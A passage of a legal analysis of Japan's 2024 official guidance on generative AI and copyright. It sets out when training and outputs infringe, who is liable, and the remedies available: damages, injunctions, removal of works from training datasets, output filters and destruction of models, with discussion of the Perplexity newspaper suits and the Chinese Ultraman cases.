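# Remedies against AI developers in the Japanese Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on AI and copyright

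## The guidance, its legal force, and the remedies Japanese law provides

In the General Understanding on AI and Copyright, a committee of Japanese experts explains how the country's existing Copyright Act applies to generative AI. The committee, the Legal Subcommittee, sits under the Cultural Council of the Agency for Cultural Affairs (Bunkachō), the government agency responsible for copyright. The subcommittee published the text on 15 March 2024 as *AI と著作権に関する考え方について*. Most of the document covers when training a model, or generating something with it, infringes copyright. A shorter part covers what remedies a rights holder can demand after an infringement, from whom, and whether the demand can extend to a dataset or to the model itself.

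### Origin and present status

In June 2023 the government's annual intellectual property programme called for clearer views on several AI questions, including the limits of the exception that covers AI training. The committee took up the task in seven meetings between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024. Its thirteen members were eight academics, four practising lawyers and a judge from the intellectual property division of the Tokyo District Court. They heard from creators, AI companies and users, and the public could comment on a draft from 23 January to 12 February 2024. Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* reports 24,938 opinions, only 73 of them from organisations. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, was one of the thirteen members. He has argued since 2016 that Japan should make the most of being a "paradise" for machine learning, a view that may influence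 his comments on contested points.

The committee explains on the opening pages that the document is not legally binding because copyright law sets out rights between private parties. No ministry enforces copyright law as it would a regulation, so no ministry can fix its meaning, and a court has to decide each case on its facts. In March 2024 there were hardly any Japanese decisions on generative AI, and the committee thought that waiting for them would leave everyone in doubt for too long. It therefore offered a reading that companies can use to judge their legal risk and that rights holders can use to enforce their rights. It did not judge any existing AI product. The committee was not unanimous, and many footnotes record the opinions of members who would have gone further, or less far, than the main text.

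The committee promised to revisit the text as court cases, technology and foreign law developed, but no revised version has appeared. The agency has instead published explanations of the original: an English overview in May 2024, described in Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024), and a checklist dated 31 July 2024, covered in National Law Review's *Japanese Government Published Checklist and Guidance Related to AI and Copyrights* (2024). On 12 June 2026 the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters adopted its yearly programme, *知的財産推進計画２０２６* (2026), which still cites the March 2024 text as the result of the committee's work and calls for ministries to update their guidelines as needed. Practitioners also treat the text as current, as in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Parliament amended the Copyright Act on 17 June 2026,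 but the change that News On Japan's *Japan Expands Copyright to Include Background Music* reports is a right to royalties for recorded music in shops and cafes.

In August 2026 the government published a code of principles on transparency and intellectual property for generative AI companies, but the March 2024 guidance's interpretation of copyright law, including remedies, still stands. Companies either follow each principle in the code or explain why they do not. The code adds a way to request information. According to the minutes of the study group that reviewed the draft, the AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), it has no legal force and does not affect any separate legal proceedings.

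### Who does what

The committee classifies people by what they do. An AI developer collects data, assembles the training dataset and trains a model. An AI service provider trains an existing model further or builds it into a product for others. An AI user generates content and uses it. One company can hold all three roles, and individuals can hold them too. For example, a hobbyist who trains a downloaded model on one illustrator's drawings is doing something the committee lists under service providers. The committee assumes that AI is a tool and that the people who use it are responsible for what they do with it. The AI user is therefore usually liable for an infringing output, though a developer or provider can sometimes be liable as well.

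### Why most training infringes nothing

Remedies require infringement, which is hard to establish for AI training. Copying a work into a computer is reproduction, which normally requires permission even when it happens inside a company. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lifts that requirement. In the translation that Ueno uses, anyone may exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, and AI training is a form of data analysis.

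Lawmakers justified the article on economic grounds. People pay for a novel or a film to read or watch it. A program that extracts statistical patterns from the novel does not take those customers away, so lawmakers assumed that it does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects. Japan first enacted an exception for data analysis in 2009, which Ueno says was before any other country, and broadened it into Article 30-4 in 2018. He considers it more robust than its foreign counterparts because it covers commercial developers, does not let rights holders opt out, and does not require the developer to have had lawful access to the copy. The committee also accepts that copying a great many works can still be "necessary", because machine learning needs a great deal of data.

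A developer can lose the exception in two ways. The first is by having an enjoyment purpose, even alongside a genuine purpose of data analysis. The committee's example is a company that deliberately overfits a model, training it so closely on certain works that it will reproduce their creative expression. The purpose at the time of copying is decisive, so later outputs are only evidence of it. A few outputs that resemble training works do not ordinarily show an enjoyment purpose, but a very large number may help to show one. The draft of 20 December 2023 referred to frequent resemblance. Ueno objected that companies would feel bound to prevent even that, and the final text requires resemblance to be "remarkably" frequent. Some scholars reject the whole approach, arguing that Article 30-4 names data analysis as a use without enjoyment and so leaves no room for a second purpose.

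The other way is through the proviso, which withdraws the exception where a use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The committee asks whether the copying competes with the market for the work or blocks a future sales channel. Suppose a publisher puts articles on its website for people to read, and also sells access to a database of them arranged for analysis. A developer who avoids the fee by scraping the website may fall under the proviso if the scraped material includes a creative part of the database. The committee would extend this to some databases not yet on sale, where the site blocks training crawlers and the owner's record suggests a sale is planned. Some members disagreed. According to one comment in the footnotes, harm to the database is not harm to each article in it, so individual authors would not be able to use the argument. A bare statement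 that the owner objects to training does not affect the exception.

A developer whose copying falls outside Article 30-4 may still be covered by another exception, such as the one for private copying. If no exception applies and the developer has no licence, the copying infringes copyright.

The same economic reasoning led the committee to reject a statutory compensation scheme, under which developers would pay for training that the law allows. If such training does not normally harm any interest the Act protects, the committee found it hard to explain in theory what the payment would be for. This argument depends on a premise that was disputed in the committee's own discussions. According to the main text, outputs that share only a creator's style do not unreasonably prejudice that creator, even if they take over the demand for the creator's work. However, there were a number of opinions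 that lost demand could count under the proviso. Anyone who accepts that view has reason to doubt that lawful training causes no harm that would justify compensation.

The committee preferred payment to come through the market, outside copyright law, and policy has taken the same approach. The 2026 programme describes a multi-year project in which the agency will test the paid supply of works as data. *Japan's AI copyright bargain* (Sekiguchi, 2026) summarises the programme as keeping training largely protected while adding talks on paying creators. For now, a rights holder who wants money for training has to sell a licence or prove infringement.

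### When an output infringes

The exception for training does not cover the model's outputs. The committee judges outputs by the conditions that Japanese courts apply to human work, which are similarity and dependence.

A new work is similar to an older one if a person can directly perceive in it the essential features of the older work's expression. The Supreme Court used this test in a 2001 decision. A shared idea, commonplace phrase or style is not enough, although the committee warns that the works in a small body of work by one artist may share creative expression as well as a style.

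Dependence means that the new work derives from the older one. With human authors, judges infer it from the chance to have seen the work and from how close the copy is. Generative AI upsets this, because a user can produce a near copy of a picture that only the model has "seen". The committee's answer turns on two facts, the user's knowledge and the training data:

- If the user knew the work, for instance because the user fed the picture into the generator or typed in its title, there is dependence.
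- If the user did not know the work but the developer trained the model on it, a court would ordinarily presume dependence. The user can rebut this by showing that technical measures, such as an output filter, keep the expression of training works from coming out. Some members would not have gone so far: in their view a filter could clear the user of negligence but could not undo the dependence.
- If the user did not know the work and it was not in the training data, the resemblance is a coincidence and nobody has infringed.

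A great deal can therefore depend on the contents of a dataset that outsiders cannot inspect. The rights holder may not need to find out what it contains, since a very close resemblance can itself support the inference. In some lawsuits, a party can obtain the data through a court order for documents. The code of August 2026 adds a voluntary route, by which a rights holder can ask a company whether particular web addresses are among its training data. According to the study group's minutes, one member, Okada, doubted how far companies would answer such requests once a dispute had begun or was close. That doubt seems justified, because the code lets a company decline to answer if it explains why.

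### The remedies, and the state of mind each requires

The Copyright Act and the general civil law offer four kinds of response to infringement. They differ mainly in what the infringer has to have known, or should have known.

| Remedy | Legal basis | What it achieves | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Copyright Act, Article 112 | Stops or prevents infringement (paragraph 1) and secures the measures needed for that (paragraph 2) | None |
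| Damages | Civil Code, Article 709 | Compensates the rights holder's loss | Intent or negligence |
| Return of unjust enrichment | Civil Code | Recovers what the infringer saved, such as a reasonable licence fee | None |
| Criminal penalties | Copyright Act, Article 119 | Punishes the infringer | Intent |

The differences matter most when a user generates a near copy without knowing the original. If the user was not negligent either, the committee concludes that the rights holder can stop the use but cannot claim damages, and that the user cannot be punished. The user may still have to pay roughly what a licence would have cost. The committee mentions this payment only when discussing users and outputs. Its open-ended list of remedies for infringing training names only injunctions, damages and penalties.

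A developer's state of mind can also affect the remedies for infringement during training. According to one opinion in the footnotes, a developer who scraped a site that did not block training crawlers might escape a finding of negligence even though the scraping infringed. On that view, the rights holder could still seek an injunction but not damages.

Claimants can seek damages and an injunction together. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes two newspaper cases against generative AI businesses, one of them brought by the Asahi and the Nikkei. Each involves a claim of around 2.2 billion yen (about 14 million US dollars) and a request for an order against copying and delivering the articles. The Asahi and Nikkei claim also rests partly on unfair competition law, because the service allegedly gave false answers while citing the two papers as its sources. The civil remedies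 may change. Sekiguchi's *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (2026) reports that the government has set up work on strengthening them and on collective enforcement.

### When Japanese law applies to a foreign developer

Many models used in Japan come from foreign companies, so a claimant may first have to show that Japanese copyright law applies. The committee treats damages and injunctions separately. A damages claim is a tort claim, and Japan's choice-of-law statute applies the law of the place where the harmful result occurred. If nobody could ordinarily have foreseen a result there, the law of the place where the infringer acted applies instead. For injunctions, the committee relies on a reading of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, that applies the law of the country whose protection the claimant seeks. In practice,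 the committee asks whether the use took place in Japan.

The committee then names some facts that make Japanese law more likely to apply:

- in training, the program that collects and copies the works runs on a server in Japan;
- in generation, the model runs on a server in Japan and its output contains an existing work;
- an online service transmits such output to users in Japan, wherever the model runs.

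It presents these as factors for a court to weigh, and a footnote mentions a wider view under which it can be enough that the user is in Japan or typed the instruction there. A clause in the terms of service choosing, for example, Californian law does not affect the rights holder, because it binds only the provider and the user. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reports that the August 2026 code covers overseas companies that serve Japan, but a voluntary code cannot settle which country's copyright law a court will apply.

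If a developer gathered its data and trained its model entirely on foreign servers, a Japanese rights holder would probably have a reasonable case that Japanese law covers infringing outputs sent to users in Japan, but a much weaker case that it covers the copying done for training. However, the rules that determine whether Japanese law governs the claim also determine whether the developer can use Article 30-4 as a defence, so a developer that copied works abroad may have to justify the copying under a foreign law with a narrower exception.

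## Whom to sue, and when money is owed

When training infringes copyright, the liable party is whoever made the copies, which may not be the company whose name users see. A developer copies works when it collects and prepares a dataset and, with some techniques, again when it feeds the data to the training program. A service provider that trains an existing model further also makes copies. If a website operator fine-tunes a downloaded model on one illustrator's drawings, the illustrator has a claim against the operator for that copying. The maker of the downloaded model is liable only for its own copies, and only if it also trained on the drawings and no exception applied. A company that only sells access to a finished model has normally made no training copies.

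Liability for infringing output is harder to assign, because a user typed the prompt and a company built or ran the system that generated the picture.

### The user, and sometimes the company

The committee starts with the user, who physically makes the copy. If only users could be liable, many rights holders would have nobody worth suing, because users are numerous, hard to trace and often unable to pay much. Article 30(1) of the Copyright Act also lets people copy works for personal or family use, so a user who generates a near copy of a manga character and keeps it at home normally does not infringe. The infringement begins when the user posts the picture online. A company that makes copies as a business cannot rely on this exception, so whether making the picture was an infringement can depend on whether the user or the company is treated as having made it.

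Japanese courts sometimes treat a party, called the normative actor, as the infringer even though someone else physically made the copy. The committee cites two Supreme Court decisions on this. In *Rokuraku II* (2011), customers remotely operated television recorders that a company kept in Japan. The court held that a company that controls such recorders and feeds broadcasts into them makes the copies, even though the customer gives the order to record. In 2022, however, it held that music schools do not perform the pieces their pupils play in lessons. The court weighed the circumstances as a whole in both cases, so neither decision gives a rule that can be applied directly to an image generator.

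For generative AI, the committee lists four circumstances:

- If a system frequently produces infringing output, the company is more likely to be the infringer.
- If the company knows that the system is very likely to produce material similar to existing works, and does nothing to prevent it, the company is again more likely to be the infringer.
- If the company has safeguards against such output, it is less likely to be the infringer.
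- If a user deliberately prompts for a copy, the company is less likely to be the infringer, provided that the system does not frequently produce infringing material.

Most of this depends on how often a system produces infringing output. A company can blame a user's deliberate prompting only if its system does not readily produce such output. But the committee gives no figure for how often is too often, and does not say which prompts a court should use to measure the rate.

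A footnote records the opinion that the company can sometimes be the physical actor itself, particularly in generating the output. The committee does not explain why, but presumably it is because generation happens on the company's machines. A company that is the physical actor could not avoid liability by citing its safeguards, because those matter only when a court is deciding whether to attribute a user's act to the company.

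Another opinion in the footnotes is that a company that is not an infringer in either sense may still owe damages under the Civil Code for aiding the user's infringement. The committee refers to a 2001 Supreme Court case about a firm that leased karaoke machines to bars without checking that they had licences for the music. Courts have found aiders liable where infringement was objectively very likely and the aider could have foreseen it and taken steps against it, but neglected a duty to do so. A company can be liable for aiding only if the user infringed, so this route does not help a rights holder when the private-use exception covers the user.

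### Training on pirate sites

The committee insists that developers avoid sites they know carry pirated works. It considers a company that knowingly collects data from such a site more likely to be the normative actor when the resulting model produces infringing output. But it does not say that training on pirated copies is always an infringement, because often only the copyright owner can tell whether a copy is illegal, and illegal copies range from whole manga on pirate sites to a social media post that quotes too much.

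Training on pirated copies does not obviously make a developer more responsible for infringing output. A model trained on a pirated copy of a comic is no more likely to reproduce it than a model trained on a purchased one, and where the file came from has little bearing on who made the output. The reasoning is more convincing for additional training. A company might fine-tune a model on a few pirated works because it wants output that strongly reflects them. If it recognises that infringement is likely and could prevent it, but does nothing, the committee considers that it has breached a duty of care.

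According to one opinion in the footnotes, a company is more likely to be liable for infringing output if it trains on a particular copy it knows is pirated and takes no technical measures to keep the work's expression out of the output. The company may know this because, for instance, the owner sent a notice. Rights holders can therefore send a letter identifying the pirated copies, which costs little and makes it much harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

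Some in the committee went further, arguing that a developer's knowledge that material was pirated, or careless ignorance of it, should weigh in favour of applying the proviso to Article 30-4. This would make the training copies themselves more likely to infringe. The copyright scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura disagrees in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* (2025), a lecture on the problems that generative AI raises for copyright law. He compares Article 30-4 with Article 47-5, which lets a service show minor extracts of works alongside the results of data processing. Article 47-5 expressly excludes extracts from material that the provider knows to be infringing, but Article 30-4 has no such exclusion. Tamura infers that developers may analyse data in bulk without checking the status of every file. His reading fits the text better, but it leaves open whether a court could count deliberate use of a pirate site as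 one circumstance among several.

### The dispute over companies' liability for output

Tamura also surveys other Japanese specialists' views on infringing output. Hisayoshi Yokoyama assigns responsibility according to whose act mainly caused the output to depend on the copyrighted work. When the user has never seen the work, the dependence comes from the training, which suggests that a company that both trains the model and offers it to the public is responsible. He would not hold a separate developer liable, since it takes no direct part in producing the output, nor a provider with suitable preventive measures.

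Yasuyuki Echi would extend liability to the maker of the trained model. In his view, a party that had an AI learn from other people's works can be the one reproducing them, even though it does not physically generate anything. Makiko Takabe, a former chief judge of the Intellectual Property High Court, accepts the Supreme Court's method of weighing all the circumstances but thinks the user will usually be the infringer. She is cautious about treating developers or providers as infringers.

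Tamura also starts from the user and gives two arguments for doing so, one of which concerns developers. Article 30-4 gives broad freedom to analyse works, while Article 47-5 sets stricter conditions for supplying the results to the public. If a court treated a developer as the party producing the output, the developer would have to meet the stricter conditions even though all it physically did was analyse data. The argument is persuasive for a developer that hands its model to others, but it does not help a company that runs its own chatbot, because that company does supply the results.

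For providers, Tamura argues instead from the consequences. An infringer can face an injunction, and because removing a work's influence from a trained model is very difficult or prohibitively expensive, he fears that a provider would have to withdraw the whole service, even from people who use it lawfully. In response to the suggestion that companies leave protected works out of their training data, he argues that this would amount to a ban on machine learning for a developer that gathers data from the internet.

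He allows exceptions. A company may be the infringer if it builds or offers a model specialised in producing images similar to particular works, or uses additional training or a retrieval system for the same purpose. He also accepts that the answer may differ where a cheap and effective safeguard exists.

Tamura's worry about injunctions does not by itself explain why a provider should not pay damages. He accepts that a provider could owe damages for aiding an infringing user, but thinks courts should not readily find negligence unless an easy safeguard was available. He therefore disagrees with Yokoyama partly about what to presume at the outset, since Yokoyama presumes that the provider is liable unless it has taken suitable precautions, and Tamura presumes that it is not liable.

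### Two Chinese judgments on Ultraman

Japan had no reported judgment on this question when Tamura wrote, so he tests the theories on two Chinese cases from 2024. The claimant in both cases held an exclusive licence to the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

In a case before the Guangzhou Internet Court, the defendant charged users for an AI illustration feature on its website. When the claimant asked for a picture of Ultraman, the site produced one that closely resembled the original character. After the claimant sued, the defendant blocked the word "Ultraman", but typing "Tiga", the name of one version of the hero, still produced a close likeness. The court held that the defendant had infringed directly and granted an injunction and damages.

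The Hangzhou Internet Court heard a case against a platform that let users train and share small add-on models using LoRA, a method of additional training that needs little computing power. One user made a model specialised in Ultraman and published it on the site, and others used it to generate and publish Ultraman pictures. The court held that the platform had aided its users' infringement, and ordered it to pay damages and take the measures needed to prevent further infringement.

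Tamura thinks only the Hangzhou result would be right under Japanese law. In his view, the Guangzhou defendant did no more than ordinary machine learning, which inevitably takes in pictures of Ultraman, and having to block every name in the series could force such a service to close. The Hangzhou platform, by contrast, made specialised models available and left the resulting images online. A court can forbid this without forcing anyone to give up general-purpose AI, and a specialised model also does more harm to the rights holder.

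The committee's approach would make the Guangzhou case closer than Tamura suggests. Two facts count against the provider: it did not block the character's name before the lawsuit, and afterwards, when it knew about the problem, its safeguard could be bypassed with one obvious word. It helps the provider that a user who types "Ultraman" is asking for the character, but only if the system does not frequently produce infringing material, and a few test prompts cannot settle that. Under Yokoyama's approach the provider would probably lose because its precautions were so weak. The theories differ less in practice for the Hangzhou platform, which can owe damages for helping the users who published the pictures even if those users are the infringers.

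### Fault, damages and the licence fee

When a rights holder claims damages from a user, the committee assesses intent or negligence separately for generating the output and for using it. For example, a designer might generate a poster image without knowing that it resembles an existing illustration, then receive a letter from the illustrator. The designer may not have been at fault when generating the image, but would find it hard to deny fault for printing more posters after the letter. For training, fault depends on the developer's conduct at the time of copying, and would be easier to prove with evidence that the developer knowingly used a pirate site or bypassed a block on crawlers.

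A rights holder often cannot show exactly what an infringement cost, so Article 114 of the Copyright Act provides several ways to calculate it:

- The claimant can multiply the number of infringing copies sold or downloaded by its own profit per copy. The court reduces the number if the claimant could not have made all those sales, but can add a licence fee for the copies it leaves out.
- The claimant can prove the infringer's profit, and the court presumes that the loss was the same amount.
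- The claimant can ask for the fee it would have received for a licence. Since 2024 the Act has expressly allowed courts to consider the fee that the parties would have agreed knowing that an infringement had already taken place, which may be higher than the ordinary rate.

Damages based on lost sales or the developer's profit are hard to calculate for generative AI. One generated picture seldom replaces one sale, and a subscription service earns its profit from a model trained on millions of works, so the share attributable to any one work is small and hard to prove. In many cases, the licence fee will be the most practical measure.

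A blameless user may owe roughly the licence fee as unjust enrichment. A user who was slightly careless owes damages, which can in principle be higher. Article 114(6) lets the court take into account that the infringer acted without intent or gross negligence, and Tamura proposes using this to reduce these damages to the licence fee. Courts have hardly ever applied the provision, partly because defendants rarely invoke it.

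The proposal is part of Tamura's answer to the criticism that his theory is too hard on users. He argues that users can keep output for private use, face no criminal penalty without intent, and would owe no more than a licence fee if they were only slightly negligent. He concedes that finding a user not negligent at all would make little difference, because the claimant could still recover the fee as unjust enrichment.

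### The newspapers' claims against Perplexity

The two newspaper lawsuits mentioned earlier are both against the American company Perplexity, over an AI search service that finds articles and uses them to answer questions. They do not concern model training, so a judgment would not directly settle what a developer owes for it.

The Yomiuri group sued first, on 7 August 2025, in the Tokyo District Court. The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025) reports that three Yomiuri companies want Perplexity to stop using their articles and pay about 2.17 billion yen. Feedbagel's news aggregator entry, *Yomiuri Shimbun Sues AI Startup Perplexity for Copyright Infringement*, puts the number of articles at 119,467, which Yomiuri counted from its server logs for February to June 2025. The claim comes to about 18,200 yen per article. NDTV's *Japan Newspaper Accuses Perplexity AI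 Of Using 120,000 Articles Without Permission* (2025) gives rounded figures of 2.2 billion yen and 120,000 articles, which produce almost the same result, a little over 120 US dollars per article.

That is the average amount Yomiuri is claiming per article, which may differ from the price of a licence. NDTV reports that the company also wants compensation for lost advertising revenue. If the 2.17 billion yen includes this, the amount for the copying itself is lower. If the court accepted every article but set the licence fee at 5,000 yen, a figure invented for illustration, the fees would come to about 597 million yen. Yomiuri would have to justify the remaining 1.57 billion yen as some other loss, such as lost advertising revenue, and show that Perplexity was at fault. Perplexity could also dispute the number of articles, since a visit in a server log does not prove that the article later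 appeared in an answer, although fetching an article may itself involve copying it.

Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued jointly on 26 August 2025 in the same court. Besides the injunction, each wants 2.2 billion yen, according to the legal news service MLex (2025). They allege that Perplexity has copied and stored their articles since at least June 2024 and has repeatedly displayed them to users. According to Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the newspapers also accuse Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website. If proven, this would be useful evidence of fault.

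The committee discusses services of this kind separately from ordinary training. Many store works in a searchable database and pass relevant passages to a model, which writes the answer. If the company builds the database to output the works' creative expression, Article 30-4 does not cover the copying. Article 47-5 may still cover it, but only for minor extracts incidental to the search or analysis. A summary that reproduces a substantial part of an article's expression would ordinarily need a licence, but one that repeats only the facts does not infringe.

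Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that Perplexity told a federal judge in New York that it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, an argument that resembles the user-first view. American law would decide that case, but *Rokuraku II* would make the same argument difficult in Tokyo. A reader who asks about the day's news does not normally choose which articles to copy. If the newspapers are right, Perplexity collects and stores the articles and feeds them into a system it controls. Even a court that began with the user would have to deal separately with the copies that the company made before anyone asked a question.

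In May 2026 Perplexity was disputing both Yomiuri's claim (OECD, *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement*, 2026) and Nikkei and Asahi's claim (OECD, *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use*, 2026). Neither case has a reported judgment.

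## Orders to stop copying, clean datasets and block outputs

Damages alone do not stop an infringer from continuing, so a rights holder who wants that needs an order under Article 112 of the Copyright Act, which does not require intent or negligence. Without ordering the AI model destroyed, a court can forbid infringing copying or output, order the destruction of infringing images, make a developer remove a work from its training dataset, or make a company restrict what its system generates. AI companies told the committee they were worried, among other things, that liability for infringement could lead to a ban on using their AI or to compulsory preventive measures. The committee allows preventive measures against these companies where further infringement is highly likely. According to the agency's July 2024 checklist, courts will limit an order to what is necessary in the particular case.

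### Stopping infringement and destroying outputs

Suppose a company uses an image generator to make a poster that closely resembles an illustrator's picture. Once the illustrator has shown similarity and dependence, a court can forbid the company from generating more infringing images or using existing ones, and can order it to destroy them.

The illustrator may be able to stop the company from publishing the poster but not from making it, because the exceptions apply separately to making an image and to using it. One exception covers private copying, Article 30-3 lets a company make such an image internally while it considers using the original with permission, and Article 35 covers copying for school lessons. None of these would normally let the company put the poster on a public website.

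Tamura thinks that if an infringing picture fills a tiny part of a printed book and the publisher cannot easily remove it, a court should sometimes award only money instead of ordering the publisher to stop selling the book. That seems sensible for a finished print run, but it is little help to a company that can replace an image on its website in minutes.

If a developer's training copies infringe, a court can forbid the developer to collect the work again. Such an order is useful while a crawler is running or likely to run again. But often the developer will have finished collecting long before the rights holder finds out, and the copies will already be in a dataset.

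### Removing a work from a training dataset

A rights holder can have a work removed from a dataset only by showing that future training on it is highly likely to involve new infringing acts, such as copying. Past infringement alone is not enough, because the committee treats removal as a way of preventing future infringement.

For example, two companies might each fine-tune an image model on the same 200 drawings by one illustrator, intending to reproduce the illustrator's expression. Both infringe in the same way and owe damages if they were at fault. One keeps the drawings for the next version of its model, and the other deletes them after training. A court could order the first company to remove the drawings, but the second no longer has them. If the second company seemed likely to collect them again, the illustrator could ask for an order against that. Its existing model might still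 produce near copies, which cleaning a dataset would not prevent.

The claimant has to show that the new training would infringe copyright, not only that it will happen. If the first company next used the drawings to train a general-purpose model, without aiming to reproduce their expression, Article 30-4 might cover the new copying. The committee does not discuss this situation, but its test seems to rule out a removal order in such a case. A developer might also argue that its training technique does not copy the data again.

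Similarly, if a system produces infringing output and the developer is itself liable as an infringer, the claimant can ask the developer to remove the work from the dataset used to develop the system, provided that the developer is highly likely to use the dataset for AI development again. The committee does not say here that the new training copies must infringe, presumably because the aim is to prevent more infringing output. If so, a developer might have to remove a work that Article 30-4 allowed it to copy. The developer could reply that removal is unnecessary because an output filter would prevent the infringement just as well.

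The checklist lists dataset removal as an order against developers only. But its advice for developers also applies to service providers that fine-tune someone else's model, so these providers could probably face the same order for their own datasets.

The committee does not say what evidence makes reuse highly likely. A series of models built on the same data would presumably help the claimant. So would a company's refusal to delete the work, since this is evidence that it means to use the work again. The committee notes that some companies already accept requests from rights holders to delete data before future training, so a rights holder has good reason to ask before suing. If the company agrees, an order may be unnecessary.

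### Refusing prompts and suppressing similar outputs

A rights holder can also ask for technical limits on a service that is already running. The developer or service provider must be liable as an infringer, and the system must be highly likely to cause further infringement. The committee says a court might, for example, require the system to refuse certain prompts or prevent output that resembles works in the training data.

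Refusing prompts is simpler, but users can get around it, as they did in the Guangzhou case by typing "Tiga" instead of "Ultraman". A filter that checks the finished image can catch a likeness whatever the user typed. But it has to measure similarity, and it may block images that share only an idea or a style with the original and so don't infringe.

Some companies have voluntarily limited what their AI services generate. The committee mentions services that refuse prompts naming living artists or asking for material that shares a work's creative expression. An effective filter would help a company avoid liability and would also make it hard for a claimant to show that further infringement was highly likely.

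An order to limit outputs may be the most useful one against a developer that trained its model abroad, because Japanese law may cover output sent to users in Japan even where it does not cover the training.

Tamura objects that a general-purpose service cannot add a filter every time someone complains. He estimates that the Ultraman series has more than a hundred versions of the hero, counting variations in design, and roughly a thousand monsters and aliens. Users may be able to generate each of them with several different words. Owners of other works could make the same demand, so he fears that such services would have to close.

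The conditions in the guidance address much of this objection. A company does not have to act on a complaint unless the claimant proves an infringement, the company's own liability, a high likelihood of more infringement and the need for the measure. One near copy obtained with a contrived prompt would rarely be enough.

But a service that readily draws hundreds of famous characters might meet the conditions for every one of them, and the total cost of filters could still be high. The committee does not say whether cost limits an order for filters, although it considers cost when it doubts that courts would order a developer to remove a work's influence from a trained model. A court could also consider cost when deciding which filters are necessary. Tamura makes an exception for cheap and easy safeguards, so he might object less to an order to block a character's best-known names than to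 one covering every possible likeness.

### Who can act when a crawler copies a database

When a developer crawls a news site instead of paying for its analysis database, its growing collection of articles may come to reproduce the database. Ueno explains that if this is sufficiently likely, the crawling already threatens the copyright in the database, and the owner of that copyright can seek a preventive order under Article 112(1) before the copying is complete.

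On Ueno's reading, the proviso withdraws the exception only for the database, not for the articles in it. He pressed this point repeatedly in the committee, which added the words "in relation to the relevant database work" at the very end of its discussions. A newspaper that owns both its articles and its database could therefore sue over the database, but a freelance writer who kept the copyright in an article could not rely on the proviso.

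Even the database owner has a good deal to prove:

- The selection or systematic arrangement of the information must be creative, and the database must be in a form that people can readily use for analysis. Ueno does not think that simply licensing an ordinary article archive for data analysis is enough.
- The crawler's collection must share that creativity. For a news database, this means the choice of subjects from everything that happens in the world, so a scattering of articles would probably not qualify.
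- The collection must also derive from the database. This could be difficult to establish if the developer copied web pages and never used the database itself.

Ueno therefore criticises the agency's checklist, which tells rights holders that they can legally prevent unlicensed training on their works by selling a dataset that contains them. An illustrator who relied on this advice might find that the claim belonged to the dataset's copyright owner. An illustrator who had compiled the dataset would own that copyright if the dataset was creative enough for protection, but could enforce it only against someone who copied a creative part of the dataset.

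Tamura would apply the proviso differently. He thinks a developer should lose the exception if it ignores a standard block on crawlers or bypasses a login, whether or not the owner plans to sell a database. He would keep the exception where a site sells access to a database but does not block crawlers, because developers could not collect data in bulk if they had to check every site for a licence. His reasoning protects anyone who blocks copying, so it could give individual authors a claim too. But his reasoning is hard to reconcile with the committee's final wording, which limits the point to the database.

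### Wording the order

Even a claimant who meets all the conditions must tell the court exactly what to order. A footnote in the guidance records the opinion that identifying what the defendant must stop and specifying the preventive measures are both problems in practice.

An order to refuse prompts containing the word "Ultraman" is clear but easy to evade. Banning any output similar to Ultraman would cover more, but the parties could argue about similarity every time the system drew a hero in a silver suit. The newspapers suing Perplexity can more easily specify what an order should cover, because they can identify their articles by title and web address.

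Datasets raise a similar difficulty. According to a description Tamura quotes, early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained using a list from the organisation LAION that pairs the web addresses of billions of images with captions. A claimant could ask a developer to remove particular addresses from such a list, but other sites may carry the same picture. An order that attached the picture and required the developer to remove every identical copy would cover more, though it would still miss cropped or redrawn versions.

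### Finding out what was in the training data

A very close resemblance between an output and a work may be enough evidence for an order against the output, but not for an order to remove the work from a dataset. To get a removal order, the claimant has to show that the developer still holds the work, and the resemblance shows at most that the developer once trained on it.

There are three ways to seek this information through a court:

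- Under Article 114-3 of the Copyright Act, the court can order the other party in an infringement case to produce documents needed to prove the infringement or calculate the loss. The holder can refuse if it has a legitimate reason.
- Under Article 223 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the court can order whoever holds a document to produce it. This can reach a developer even when the rights holder has sued only the user.
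- Under Article 226 of the same code, a party can have the court ask the holder to send a document.

The committee discusses these procedures from the perspective of a user trying to prove that the model was not trained on the work. The checklist says that rights holders can use them too. It also encourages developers to tell users where their training data came from, as far as technology and trade secrets allow.

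Sometimes the output contains evidence of what was in the training data. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in the United States, it showed the court a Stable Diffusion picture of footballers with a garbled Getty watermark. Tamura thinks the watermark supports an inference that the training data included Getty pictures of this kind, even though the generated picture is not similar enough to the photograph shown beside it to infringe under Japanese law. He also points to dictionary publishers, who plant odd examples to catch copyists. Japanese courts have accepted such traps as evidence of copying, and an artist or publisher could try something similar online.

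The checklist warns that whoever relies on an exception such as Article 30-4 generally has to prove that its conditions are met. It recommends that developers record which datasets they used, how their crawlers chose material, and why they trained the model as they did. A developer that deletes a dataset and all these records may escape an order to remove a work from the dataset, but could then struggle to prove that the original copying was lawful.

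## When a trained model itself can be destroyed

Cleaning a dataset does not change a model that a developer has already trained, and users can sometimes get around an output filter. A rights holder may therefore want a court to order the model itself destroyed, which in practice means deleting the files that store its parameters. The committee expects courts to refuse this for most models, but says an order may be possible when a model readily reproduces works from its training data.

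### What a court can order destroyed

Article 112(2) lists three kinds of things that a court can order destroyed:

- things that constitute the infringing act, such as the film print shown at an unlicensed screening;
- things made by the infringing act, such as pirated copies of a book;
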